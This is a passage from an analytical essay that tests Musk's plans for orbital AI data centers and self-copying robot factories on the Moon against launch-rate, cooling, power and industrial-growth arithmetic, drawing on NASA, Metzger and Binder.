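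Musk has sometimes been more careful. When asked on an earnings call when Optimus production would start, he said he needed to "inject some reality into the situation" (Wayt, *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call*). In July he warned that the early part of the production ramp would be long and flat, which so far looks right.

### Does the robot need to look like a person?

Some robotics experts think the human shape is a mistake. RJ Scaringe, the chief executive of the electric carmaker Rivian, told CNN that people evolved their shape for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. He said copying human anatomy adds cost because each degree of freedom needs its own motor, gearbox and electronics. Scaringe has a commercial interest in the argument, since his other company, Mind Robotics, builds factory robots without legs. But the head of another robotics company, who spoke anonymously,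 agreed that wheels are better on flat floors and questioned whether five is the right number of fingers. Critics compare humanoids to an early car in the shape of a mechanical horse, according to KSL, which carried the CNN article.

Defenders of humanoids usually reply that people have built the world for human bodies. A robot with legs and hands can climb stairs, open doors and use ordinary tools, so a customer can give it a new job without rebuilding the workplace. That could make one expensive general-purpose robot cheaper than ten specialized machines that stand idle most of the time. On the July call, Elluswamy gave Tesla's other main reason, which is that a robot shaped like a person can learn more directly from people.

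The first reply is much weaker on the Moon or Mars, where there are no stairs, doors or workbenches, and whoever designs the first factory can choose the tools and robots together. NASA's 1980 team chose front loaders for mining, and its factory's paved floor would have suited wheels. Wheeled rovers have also driven over rough ground on the Moon since 1970 and on Mars since 1997.

Scaringe's objection is stronger for a self-copying factory, because an extra joint that just costs money on Earth is another motor and gearbox the factory must make from rock. By the usual count, 12 of the 2022 prototype's 28 body actuators were in its legs. Replacing the legs with a base on four powered wheels would save about eight actuators per robot. A wheeled robot also wouldn't fall over when its power failed.

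The case for human-like arms and hands is stronger. A new industrial site would constantly need unforeseen repairs, and a robot with general-purpose hands could do them without a special machine for each, which would reduce the kinds of parts that had to be made. Tesla could also train such robots with data from human workers and test them for millions of hours on Earth before sending any into space. If people later settled at the site, as Musk intends, they could share tools with the robots.

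Optimus would keep most of these advantages if its legs were replaced with a wheeled base, and it would probably be more useful for most of the work. It would struggle with ladders and steep, broken ground, so some walking robots might also be useful on a lunar base.

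## Launching the computers, the robots and their power supply

The first robots on the Moon, whatever their shape, will have to get there on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. SpaceX also needs Starship to launch the orbital data centers that Musk expects to pay for the rest of the plan, and these would take far more flights than the robots.

### A terawatt a year

In the merger memo, Musk assumed that each ton of satellite would carry 100 kilowatts of computing. Launching a million tons a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually, as DFJ Growth's *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity’s Future* recounts. Adding a terawatt a year would take ten million tons. SpaceX would need 50,000 launches a year, or one every ten and a half minutes, if each Starship carried 200 tons, and 100,000 if each carried 100 tons.

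Neither launch rate reported so far is high enough. Musk wrote in the memo of hourly launches carrying 200 tons each, according to Universe Today. Benzinga reported in August 2026 that SpaceX was developing 17 Starship pads, which together could eventually handle more than 15,000 launches a year.

| Launches | Tons a year | Computing added each year |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Falcon rockets now | 2,500 | 0.25 GW |
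| 15,000 Starships with 100 tons each | 1.5 million | 150 GW |
| One Starship an hour with 200 tons | 1.75 million | 175 GW |
| 15,000 Starships with 200 tons each | 3 million | 300 GW |
| 50,000 Starships with 200 tons each | 10 million | 1,000 GW (1 terawatt) |

Musk gave the Falcon figure on the August earnings call. He also said on the call that SpaceX was working towards a million tons a year with Starship and would ultimately reach ten million, Gerut reported. The terawatt requires exactly ten million tons a year, but that would take more than three times as many launches as the 17 pads could handle, even with the larger payload.

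SpaceX's first satellite design, unveiled in June as AI1, makes the job harder. It averages 120 kilowatts of computing and provides 70 kilowatts per ton, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Expands Its Mission to Include AI* (2026). At that ratio, a terawatt weighs about 14 million tons. Later designs may well do better, and SpaceX was still telling investors in June to expect more than 100 kilowatts per ton.

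### What Starship has done so far

SpaceX had put a total of about 7,400 tons into orbit by March 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market debut. Under the terawatt plan, it would launch that much every six and a half hours.

Starship carried none of those 7,400 tons. Its 13th test flight, in July, was suborbital, like all the flights before it. It carried 20 of the new V3 Starlink satellites (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX's 13th Starship flight test launches with Starlink's next-gen satellites*). Scientific American reported that the ship released them before splashing down, and that a fire broke out briefly afterward.

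Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight. *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) reports that one of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early. The ship completed nearly two orbits, fewer than planned, and the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico. The ship released 26 Starlink satellites, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX's Starship finally reaches orbit and puts 26 Starlink satellites into space* (2026). According to SpaceX's filing, one Starship should eventually carry up to 60 V3 satellites, so if these were V3s, the ship carried fewer than half that number.

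SpaceX designed the current version of Starship to lift 100 tons and hopes to double that in later versions. Benzinga reported that Musk has predicted 10,000 Starship launches a year by the end of the decade, although the company doesn't expect to launch from its planned Louisiana spaceport until 2029.

Launch capacity would have to grow 4,000-fold to go from 2,500 tons a year to ten million. SpaceX launched Falcon rockets 7 times in 2015 and about 165 times in 2025, a 24-fold increase that no other launch company has come close to matching. If its annual tonnage grew that fast every decade, SpaceX would reach ten million tons a year in about 26 years. Starship's bigger payload could shorten that, but reaching a terawatt a year before 2040 looks very unlikely.

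### The licence for a million satellites

American satellite companies need the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license their radio links. On 30 January 2026, three days before it announced the merger, SpaceX applied to operate up to a million orbital data center satellites (FCC, 2026). Amazon and Viasat, which run competing satellite networks, objected. Astronomers and environmental groups raised concerns about the brightness of the satellites and the effects of launches and re-entries on the atmosphere.

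SpaceX replied in March, in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), that the satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up and would communicate mostly by laser. It also said it would launch them in phases and monitor the effects on the atmosphere.

The 0.005% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the satellites would not be spread evenly. In SpaceX's example arrangement, some orbits are single rings of more than 11,000 satellites. A ring at that height is about 45,000 kilometres around, so the satellites would follow one another about 4 kilometres apart, a distance each covers in half a second. They all move in the same direction at the same speed, which reduces the risk of collision, but a satellite that lost control could drift into its neighbours. Each would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to *FCC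 greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

Musk's line in the memo that "it's always sunny in space" is roughly true for only half of the satellites in the same example. Those are in near-polar orbits, where they can stay in sunlight almost all the time. The other half have orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, and at those heights they would spend a quarter to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. They would need batteries to keep working during that time.

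The FCC approved the system, which SpaceX calls Starmind, on 25 November 2026. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the commission considered the effects on astronomy and the environment outside its jurisdiction, and that the American Astronomical Society was "disheartened and dismayed". The approval restricts SpaceX's use of radio frequencies and requires it to protect existing networks from interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

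SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the planned satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and all by 2040. The company hopes to begin in 2028, but even meeting the deadlines would be hard. From 2035 to 2040 it would have to launch 180,000 satellites a year, or about 3,500 a week. In February it was making roughly 70 Starlink satellites a week at its plant near Seattle. It plans to open a factory for AI satellites and solar cells in Bastrop, Texas, by the end of 2027, Basenor reported.

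Even the full million satellites would fall far short of the terawatt plan. If each averaged 120 kilowatts, as AI1 does, they would supply 120 gigawatts. To add a terawatt, SpaceX would have to launch more than eight million such satellites every year, so it would need either much larger satellites or a licence for many more.

### Cooling, cost and repair

People often say that cooling computers in space is easy because space is cold. *xAI Blasts Off*, a newsletter article on the merger, mentions this argument while listing reasons to doubt the plan. The difficulty is that a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose it only as infrared radiation. The power it sheds is

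P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

where A is the radiating area, T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε measures how well the surface radiates, with 1 as the maximum. At 60°C and with an ε of 0.9, a square metre of panel sheds about 630 watts from each face. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so AI1 would need about 95 square metres of panel, radiating from both sides and kept edge-on to the Sun. Its solar panels would cover some 350 square metres if they were 25% efficient.

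The cooling is therefore physically possible, and the radiators needn't be larger than the solar panels. Keeping the weight down is harder. The International Space Station's main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts, and the station weighs more than 400 tons. AI1 would have to shed 120 kilowatts while weighing about two tons in total, including its computers.

SpaceX lists radiative cooling among the advantages of orbit. It also told investors that it had "already solved many of the significant technical hurdles" with Starlink, and that no other company could build orbital data centers at scale in the near term. Starlink is good evidence that SpaceX can mass-produce satellites, connect them by laser and steer thousands around one another. It is weaker evidence that SpaceX can cool an orbital data center, because a Starlink satellite relays data and doesn't run AI chips at full power all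 day.

SpaceX's filing sets a target launch price at least 99% below the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which means $185 or less. A gigawatt of satellites at 100 kilowatts per ton weighs 10,000 tons, so launching it at $185 per kilogram would cost $1.85 billion. At the $2,700 per kilogram the filing gives for the first Falcon 9, it would cost $27 billion.

In return, SpaceX saves mainly on electricity. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt data center on Earth would spend about $2.2 billion on power in five years, roughly the lifespan of a Starlink satellite. Even at the target launch price, these savings would barely cover the launch and leave little for the solar panels and radiators.

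SpaceX also argues that satellites don't have to wait for a connection to the power grid. This could be worth a lot to a company that wants hundreds of gigawatts quickly. But SpaceX says it brought the first part of its newest data center on Earth into service in 91 days, which weakens the argument for now.

Musk estimated in the memo that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. An analysis in Space War argued that if SpaceX believed this, it would not be negotiating contracts for ground-based computing through May 2029. A company can need ground computers while it builds satellites, but the negotiations do suggest that nobody at SpaceX is relying on Musk's date. The company also warned investors that its orbital data centers and its settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technologies and might not make money, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX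 says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires such warnings, so they are weaker evidence than voluntary ones would be.

Nobody will visit a million satellites to replace broken parts. SpaceX plans to test the hardware on Earth until the weakest units fail, and to move work from failed satellites to healthy ones. This should keep the service running, but the broken computers would be lost. If 5% of the computers failed each year, the constellation would lose nearly a quarter of its computing in five years. AI chips also become outdated quickly, and an owner on Earth can replace them without buying new solar panels and radiators. Sutherland's *From Starlink to SkyMind*, which calls the idea "feasible, but not easy", also lists radiation and debris as problems.

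That seems about right. Google is working on a similar project and could launch a prototype in 2027, according to Fortune (2026), and Smith counts nine companies with plans for orbital data centers. Small data centers will probably work, but it is much less certain that they will be profitable enough to pay for factories on the Moon.

### Why the plan needs the Moon

Musk thinks SpaceX can launch at most about a terawatt a year from Earth. He told xAI staff in February that to go further "you have to go to the moon", according to TechCrunch's *Musk needed a new vision for SpaceX and xAI*. Lunar factories would build the satellites, and a mass driver would launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts of them into deep space each year, according to the memo quoted in Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon*.

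The mass driver is the more plausible half of this proposal. Escape velocity is 2.4 kilometres a second on the Moon and 11.2 on the Earth, so escaping the Moon's gravity takes about a twentieth of the energy. The Moon also has no air to slow the cargo down. Each kilogram needs about 2.8 million joules, so one gigawatt of electricity, used with perfect efficiency, could launch 11 million tons a year. That is slightly more than the 50,000 Starship flights in the terawatt plan would carry.

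But the satellites would have to survive the launch. A track that accelerated them at 100 times Earth's gravity would be 2.9 kilometres long, but folded solar panels and thin radiators might not tolerate that acceleration. At ten times Earth's gravity, the track would have to be 29 kilometres long. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill worked on mass drivers in the 1970s, but those that exist today can launch only small payloads, according to Cislunarspace's *SpaceX and xAI Propose Lunar Electromagnetic Catapults* (2026).

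The factories are a much larger problem. At 100 kilowatts per ton, a thousand terawatts of satellites weigh ten billion tons, about five times as much as all the steel the world makes in a year. To launch them in a year, the mass drivers would have to throw 317 tons every second, using about 0.9 terawatts, or a quarter of the world's present electricity.

SpaceX could not ship that much industry to the Moon. NASA's 1980 factory would have made its own weight in products each year. At that productivity, making ten billion tons of satellites a year would take ten billion tons of factories, and Starship would need a thousand years to lift them even at ten million tons a year. If lunar factories were ten times as productive, lifting them would still take a century. Factories on the Moon would therefore have to build most of the others.

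At this stage, Musk's plan needs self-copying industry. He could run orbital data centers, and perhaps a lunar factory or two, without it, but he can't reach a thousand terawatts a year with machines delivered from Earth.

The factories could also import only a small amount of chips and other materials. If Starship delivered ten million tons a year to the Moon, imports could make up only 0.1% of the satellites' weight, or one kilogram per ton. An AI chip that draws a kilowatt contains roughly five grams of silicon, including its memory, so a one-ton satellite would need about half a kilogram. Bare chips would just fit within the limit, but circuit boards, cables and cooling plates wouldn't, so the factories would have to make those on the Moon.

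SpaceX has given no timeline, budget or plan for sending robots to the Moon and has not said it will use Optimus there, according to eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon*. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, thinks Optimus is the likely choice.

### What a million robots could make with a gigawatt

The million robots and one gigawatt of solar power in Musk's August post come to one kilowatt per robot. The 2022 prototype used about 500 watts when walking briskly, so a million robots walking at that pace could use half the supply, not counting the power needed for furnaces.

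At 70 kilograms each, Musk's latest figure, the robots would weigh 70,000 tons in total, not counting mining equipment, furnaces, machine tools or solar panels.

NASA's lunar factory would have used 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tons of machinery a year, or about 149 megawatt-hours per ton. Smelters on Earth use around 15 megawatt-hours to make a ton of aluminium, so NASA's figure is not absurdly low for turning soil into finished machines. At that rate, a gigawatt running continuously for a year would supply about 8.8 million megawatt-hours, enough to make roughly 59,000 tons of machinery.

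That estimate could easily be off by several times. NASA's component estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, so a gigawatt would produce between 9,000 and 210,000 tons a year. NASA's design also had far fewer robots to power and far simpler chips to make.

Sunlight cuts the output further. Musk didn't say whether his gigawatt was the rating of the panels or the average power they would deliver. If it was the rating, as is usual for solar power, the results depend on where the panels stand:

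| Location | Average power | Machinery made per year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant full sunlight | 1,000 MW | 59,000 tons |
| Most of the Moon | 500 MW | 29,000 tons |
| Mars, under clear skies | 215 MW | 13,000 tons |

The lower two rows assume that the panels turn to follow the Sun. Panels lying flat would produce about a third less.

Because the lunar night lasts two weeks, spreading the power evenly over day and night would require 177 gigawatt-hours of storage. Lithium-ion batteries that store 200 watt-hours per kilogram would weigh almost 900,000 tons, more than twelve times as much as the robots. Without that storage, a robot sitting still would drain a battery like the prototype's in less than a day, and the molten salt or rock in the furnaces would solidify. Cantrell told Gerut that a lunar base would need nuclear power for this reason. On Mars the night lasts about twelve hours, so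 13,000 tons of batteries would be enough.

Milled's *SpaceX & the Sentient Sun* points out that some ridges near the Moon's south pole get almost continuous sunlight and that the craters beside them contain ice. A first base will probably go there. But a gigawatt takes about three square kilometres of solar panels, which would have to stand upright because the Sun stays close to the horizon at the pole. A single wall of panels 100 metres high would be 29 kilometres long. The best-lit ridges are only a few kilometres long, and panels placed behind one another would be in shadow. The pole could easily power a small seed, but perhaps not one as large as Musk's.

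### How many landings it would take

A Starship arrives in Earth orbit with nearly empty tanks, so it can't go on to the Moon until other Starships have refuelled it. One lunar mission would take more than ten tanker launches, according to Teslarati. SpaceX has to demonstrate this refuelling before it can land astronauts for NASA, which is aiming for 2028. Basenor's *Elon Musk's Lunar Vision* gave June 2026 as the target for the first demonstration, but Starship didn't reach orbit until three months after that date.

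The same article puts Starship's cargo capacity to the lunar surface at more than 100 tons. The estimates below assume 100 tons of cargo and ten tankers per landing, solar panels that produce 100 watts per kilogram, and a factory that, like NASA's, makes its own weight in a year.

| Cargo | Tons | Landings | Launches, with tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million robots | 70,000 | 700 | 7,700 |
| One gigawatt of solar panels | 10,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
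| Factory making 59,000 tons a year | 59,000 | 590 | 6,500 |
| Total | 139,000 | 1,390 | 15,300 |

Sending the whole seed, including its million robots, to the Moon would take about a year of launches at the full capacity of SpaceX's 17 planned pads. At the target price of $185 per kilogram and 100 tons per launch, that would cost around $280 billion, roughly ten times what the robots might cost to make. If Musk's orbital business grew to the size he describes, SpaceX would spend several times that much every year to launch a terawatt of satellites at the same price.

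Mars would be slower to supply than the Moon. Ships can leave for it only during a few weeks every 26 months, and the journey takes about six months. A missing spare part could therefore hold up work for more than two years, whereas a lunar base could get one in days.

Starting a self-copying system with a million robots is a little odd, and Musk hasn't explained the number. If a thousand were enough, SpaceX could land them in one flight and let them build the rest. Musk may think that a complete industry needs a million workers, as von Neumann thought that a machine needed a minimum number of parts, or he may want a quick start.

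### Steering robots from far away

Shaikh guessed that Musk's February post imagined computers in space controlling robots on other planets, but the speed of light would delay their instructions. Mars is between 55 million and 401 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes 6 to 45 minutes to get there and back. A robot that sent a picture to a computer in Earth orbit and kept walking at one metre a second would cover between 370 metres and 2.7 kilometres before its instructions arrived. About every 26 months, Mars also passes behind the Sun and reliable contact stops for about two weeks.

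Putting the computers in orbit makes almost no difference to how long their signals take to reach Mars. A signal from a satellite 1,000 kilometres up would arrive about three thousandths of a second sooner than one from a data center in Texas. Orbital data centers could still help by training the robots' neural networks, designing equipment and planning the coming weeks' work, but so could computers on the ground.

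Steering robots on the Moon from Earth is practical because a signal makes the round trip in only 2.6 seconds. (Gerut quotes Cantrell saying a text message takes about ten minutes, which can't be right for the signal itself.) Soviet operators drove two rovers on the Moon from Earth in the early 1970s, and the second covered 39 kilometres in about four months. A person or computer on Earth could tell a lunar robot which rock to pick up, or take over when it got stuck.

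The robots would still need computers on the Moon to control their balance and grip, because an object dropped there from a height of one metre lands after 1.1 seconds, before images of its fall can reach Earth.

SpaceX could avoid the signal delay to Mars by putting some of its satellites in low Martian orbit, where a signal would take a few thousandths of a second to reach the ground. If a million robots needed 100 to 200 megawatts of computing, as the target for Terafab implies, SpaceX would have to send roughly 2,000 to 4,000 satellites like AI1, allowing for the weaker sunlight at Mars. At about two tons each, they would add 4,000 to 8,000 tons to the first shipment.

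## How fast the copies would multiply

A population that doubles at a steady pace follows a simple formula:

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

M₀ is the mass at the start, t is the time since then, and T is the doubling time. NASA's 1980 team started with 100 tons and assumed that T was one year, so the mass would grow roughly a thousandfold in ten years. Freitas and Merkle write that the factory's solar cells would by then supply about two gigawatts. That is twice the power in Musk's August post.

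| Doubling time | 100 tons after 10 years | 100 tons after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 105 million tons | 110 trillion tons |
| 1 year | 102,400 tons | 105 million tons |
| 2 years | 3,200 tons | 102,400 tons |
| 5 years | 400 tons | 1,600 tons |

A factory that doubled in size every two years instead of every year would be 32 times smaller after ten years and about a thousand times smaller after twenty. So the doubling time matters far more than the size of the seed, but nobody has measured it because no such factory exists.

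Slow doubling may also explain why Musk wants to start with a million robots. With their panels and a matching factory, they would weigh about 139,000 tons. A 100-ton seed that doubled every year would reach that mass in ten and a half years, so SpaceX could avoid nearly all the launches by waiting. If doubling took five years, the wait would be 52 years, and a big first shipment would make much more sense.

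Musk's own seed might double in about 20 months in constant sunlight. This assumes that a gigawatt makes 59,000 tons of machinery a year and that each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. The doubling time in years is then the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) times the seed's 139,000 tons, divided by 59,000. It rises to about 3.3 years on most of the Moon, where the panels are dark half the time, and to 7.4 years on Mars. Panels are light compared with the rest of the seed, so sending enough of them to run the Martian factory at full speed would cut its doubling time to about two years. All these figures depend on NASA's rough estimate of energy per ton.

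They also leave out wear. In 1984 the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, pointed out that a robot industry grows exponentially only if it makes machines faster than they wear out. A factory that makes its own weight in machinery every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years if nothing fails, but only 357-fold if a fifth of its machinery fails each year, and 58-fold if half does. If the machines last only a year, it doesn't grow at all. Tesla's trouble with the durability of Optimus's hands would therefore be more serious on the Moon than it is in Fremont.

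### What imports cost over time

If a factory imports 4% of its new mass, its imports grow as fast as it does. A 100-ton seed that doubles yearly needs 4 tons from Earth in the first year, a small fraction of one Starship's cargo. In the tenth year, the factory adds 51,200 tons of machinery and needs about 2,050 tons from Earth.

| Share imported | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 tons | 5,120 tons | 5.2 million tons |
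| 4% | 4 tons | 2,048 tons | 2.1 million tons |
| 1% | 1 ton | 512 tons | 520,000 tons |
| 0.1% | 0.1 tons | 51 tons | 52,000 tons |

Eventually shipments from Earth can't keep up with the factory's growth. If SpaceX could land ten million tons a year on the Moon, a factory that imports 4% of its machinery would reach that limit in its 23rd year. From then on it could add at most 250 million tons of machinery a year, so its growth would be linear.

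Whether a replicator can rely on imported parts depends on how many doublings its owner wants. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote in 1990 that it was "not cost effective to carry self-replication to the 100% level." He wanted only seven doublings, which would grow a seed of less than 50 tons into an industry that could process 100,000 tons of lunar material a year. Importing 4 to 10% of the new mass would have meant shipping about 250 to 640 tons in all, which is easily worth it to avoid building a chip plant on the Moon. Musk's plan to make a thousand terawatts of satellites a year would need about 16 doublings even after the million robots had landed, far too many for O'Neill's approach.

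O'Neill's timetable was much too optimistic. He thought doubling times could be as short as two months. He also thought pilot plants could be running by 2000, with full production between 2002 and 2005, but nobody has built a pilot plant.

### An industry that starts crude

The most detailed plan for reaching full closure in stages is *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), written at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in about 2012. The industry it describes cannot copy itself at first. The first shipment weighs 7.7 tons and includes five small excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers, a machine that makes solar cells, and three humanoid robots. This equipment turns lunar soil into about 4 kilograms of parts an hour.

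The second generation is worse than the first because its builders have only crude alloys, so its machines weigh 2.5 times as much for the same work. The team compares them to machines from the 1700s. Each later generation makes better materials and more of its own electronics. The industry can advance much faster than Earth's did because engineers on Earth already know how everything works.

| Generation | Who runs the robots | Electronics made on the Moon |
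|---|---|---|
| 1 | People on Earth, by remote control | None |
| 2 and 2.5 | People on Earth | A few crude components |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | 90%, but no chips |
| 4 | The robots, closely supervised | 95%; lithography machines under construction |
| 5 | The robots, loosely supervised | 99%, including chips |
| 6 | The robots, almost alone | 100% |

The team modeled this plan in a spreadsheet that tracked mass, energy and production time. In the fast version, each generation lasts two years and the printers run whenever there is sunlight, which is 70% of the time. Earth sends 41 tons, and the industry ends up with as much as 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. In the slow version, the machines work at half that rate, which leaves time for experiments and repairs. Earth sends only 12 tons over about 20 years, and the industry ends up with 60 robots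 and 156 tons of equipment, roughly 250 times less equipment than in the fast version.

Other assumptions matter nearly as much. Cutting the share of time with sunlight from 70% to 40% leaves the industry less than a tenth of the size. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, Earth has to send 83 tons. The weakest assumption is that the printers produce half a kilogram an hour. Commercial printers at the time produced 0.10 to 0.15, and at that speed a generation could take ten years. The team suggested printing moulds and casting most parts in aluminium or iron, much as NASA's factory would have done. Some metal printers are now fast enough, although the fastest tend to be the least precise.

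Chips look harder to make now than they did in the model. In the slow version, the entire industry weighs 156 tons, barely more than one of ASML's newest lithography machines. The team expected the first lunar chips to be much cruder than Earth's, and at that scale they would have to be. The industry could probably make chips to control its own furnaces, but it couldn't make the processor of a modern humanoid.

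Metzger and colleagues took their robotics forecast from Moravec, who ranked robots by comparing their abilities with those of animals. A "lizard" robot recognises objects and uses them sensibly, a "mouse" learns from success and failure, a "monkey" keeps a mental model of the world and of others in it, and a "human" reasons abstractly. Metzger's team expected robots to reach the lizard level by 2020 and to move up one level every ten years after that, matching humans by 2050. It thought mouse-level robots would be enough to complete the work on the Moon.

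The 2020 date held up well, and the 2030 date for the mouse level probably will too, since robots already learn by trial and error in laboratories and Tesla is building its Academy to do this at scale. But the team got the order wrong, because abstract reasoning came decades early, before dexterity. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that AI systems are producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. No humanoid can yet do an unfamiliar manual job reliably. Planning and designing a lunar factory should therefore be easier than the team expected, but assembling it will still take manual skills that humanoids don't yet reliably have.

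The team did not call its industry a "self-replicator" because no machine or site in it copies itself. For example, one laboratory might make all the chips and ship them to factories elsewhere, as happens on Earth.

### Robots that build robots on Earth

Robots will almost certainly build robots on Earth before they do on the Moon. A factory on Earth can buy whatever it can't make, so robots can take over the work one job at a time.

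*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. If that continued, the world would make 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, doubles only about every eight years.

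They also considered a scenario in which humanoids became capable of most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. They judged output of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The first obstacle would be the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Today's world supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and hands as complicated as Optimus's could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. The forecast leaves out robots that help build robots, which, according to the report, should matter only after people have put many capable ones to work.

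Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asked how fast an economy could grow once robots did all the work. He used government input-output tables, which record what each American industry buys from every other. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer technical series, he combines them with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. For every kind of good, the economy has to satisfy this balance:

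output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

Here g is the growth rate. The highest g that works for every industry at once is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the same von Neumann, who showed in the 1930s how to calculate it. Dividing 0.693 by g gives the doubling time. Binder started with free labour and factories running day and night, then added one complication after another:

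| Complication added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel cost more | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes 1 month to install and buildings take 6 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last complication hardly applies to the Moon, where at first there would be no one to consume anything.

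Making robots accounts for only about 1.4% of this economy's output, even at $30,000 each, while construction and machinery account for 37%. A robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, so the economy can easily afford enough of them, and growth depends mainly on everything else. Musk's self-copying system of robots and solar panels leaves out most of what this economy would build.

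Today's economy couldn't immediately start doubling every year, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates in its second part that electricity and other utilities would take about four years to double and roughly another two to double again. In its third part, it estimates doubling times of four to eight months using production methods suited to cheap robot labour. Some of the best methods are old. A 1947 steel mill used more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which is an advantage when labour is cheap.

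Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a post from the research organisation Forethought, also start from a doubling time of about a year, but expect it to shorten because manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. They estimate from the record of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. The number of robots would then become infinite within six years, which is impossible, so some physical limit must stop the acceleration.

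The post uses biology to estimate that limit. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds duckweed, a floating plant that doubles in under two days, and argues that engineers, unlike evolution, can make large investments now for faster growth later. These examples show that fast copying is physically possible, but they are weaker evidence about machines, because a fruit fly eats food that other organisms have already made and doesn't have to produce materials like steel.

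### What would hold them back

Energy is the most basic constraint. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post objected that a factory powered by solar panels can't double faster than a panel can collect the energy needed to make another panel, which takes about a year with present technology. Another replied that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, doubles in days. The objection therefore holds for current panels, though better ones are possible. Binder calculated a doubling time of about 18 months for an economy that runs on solar power and four hours of batteries, but he has since agreed with a critic that four hours of storage is not enough. A lunar industry away from the poles would need two weeks of storage.

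Mining makes up only about 1% of output on Earth, so growth would barely slow even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc took two or three times as much equipment to extract. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. These estimates assume that there are ores to mine. The critic who questioned the batteries also calculated that extracting the world's current output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. Ordinary rock may be the only source of copper on the Moon, so Binder's reassuring result doesn't apply there.

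Construction time sets a harder limit as growth speeds up. Suppose an industry makes k times its own value in new equipment each year, and each piece takes τ years to start work. The growth rate is then the solution of

g = k × e^(−gτ)

If k is 2, the industry doubles in about four months without a delay and in seven months with a six-month delay. Making the factories twice as productive would halve the doubling time without a delay, but with the six-month delay it would only cut it from seven months to five. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which is close to the best anyone has done, and most factories take one to two years. A Martian industry that had to wait up to 26 months for an imported part would grow even more slowly, unless it kept large stocks of parts.

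The last objection is that the slowest tasks would limit growth. Jones and Tonetti, economists who have measured how automation affected American growth over 70 years, treat every task as essential, so total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks. Binder accepts a version of this, but argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then someone would probably have automated the rest. The same arithmetic applies to imports to the Moon, where a factory that needs 4% of its mass from Earth can make 25 times the mass it imports. The two sides mostly disagree about how long the last few tasks would take to automate.

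Chip production is the most likely bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced chips might be the main constraint, because making them is complex and the equipment takes a long time to build. Binder answered that chips need only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that planners could make up for long delays by expanding production early. The commenter wasn't convinced, and suggested the problem might appear after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder admitted that he hadn't looked into it in detail. His tables record how much money goes into chip plants, but they can't show whether money alone would be enough to double the supply of lithography machines every year.

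### How much faster AI research would help

AI that speeds up its own development would help most with the work that engineers can do on a computer. A large group of AI agents might now take only days to write the full parts list that NASA's team never had time for. They could also look for designs that use fewer materials and fewer kinds of parts. Better AI might also make up for cheap hardware, since some robots already do precise work with simple grippers.

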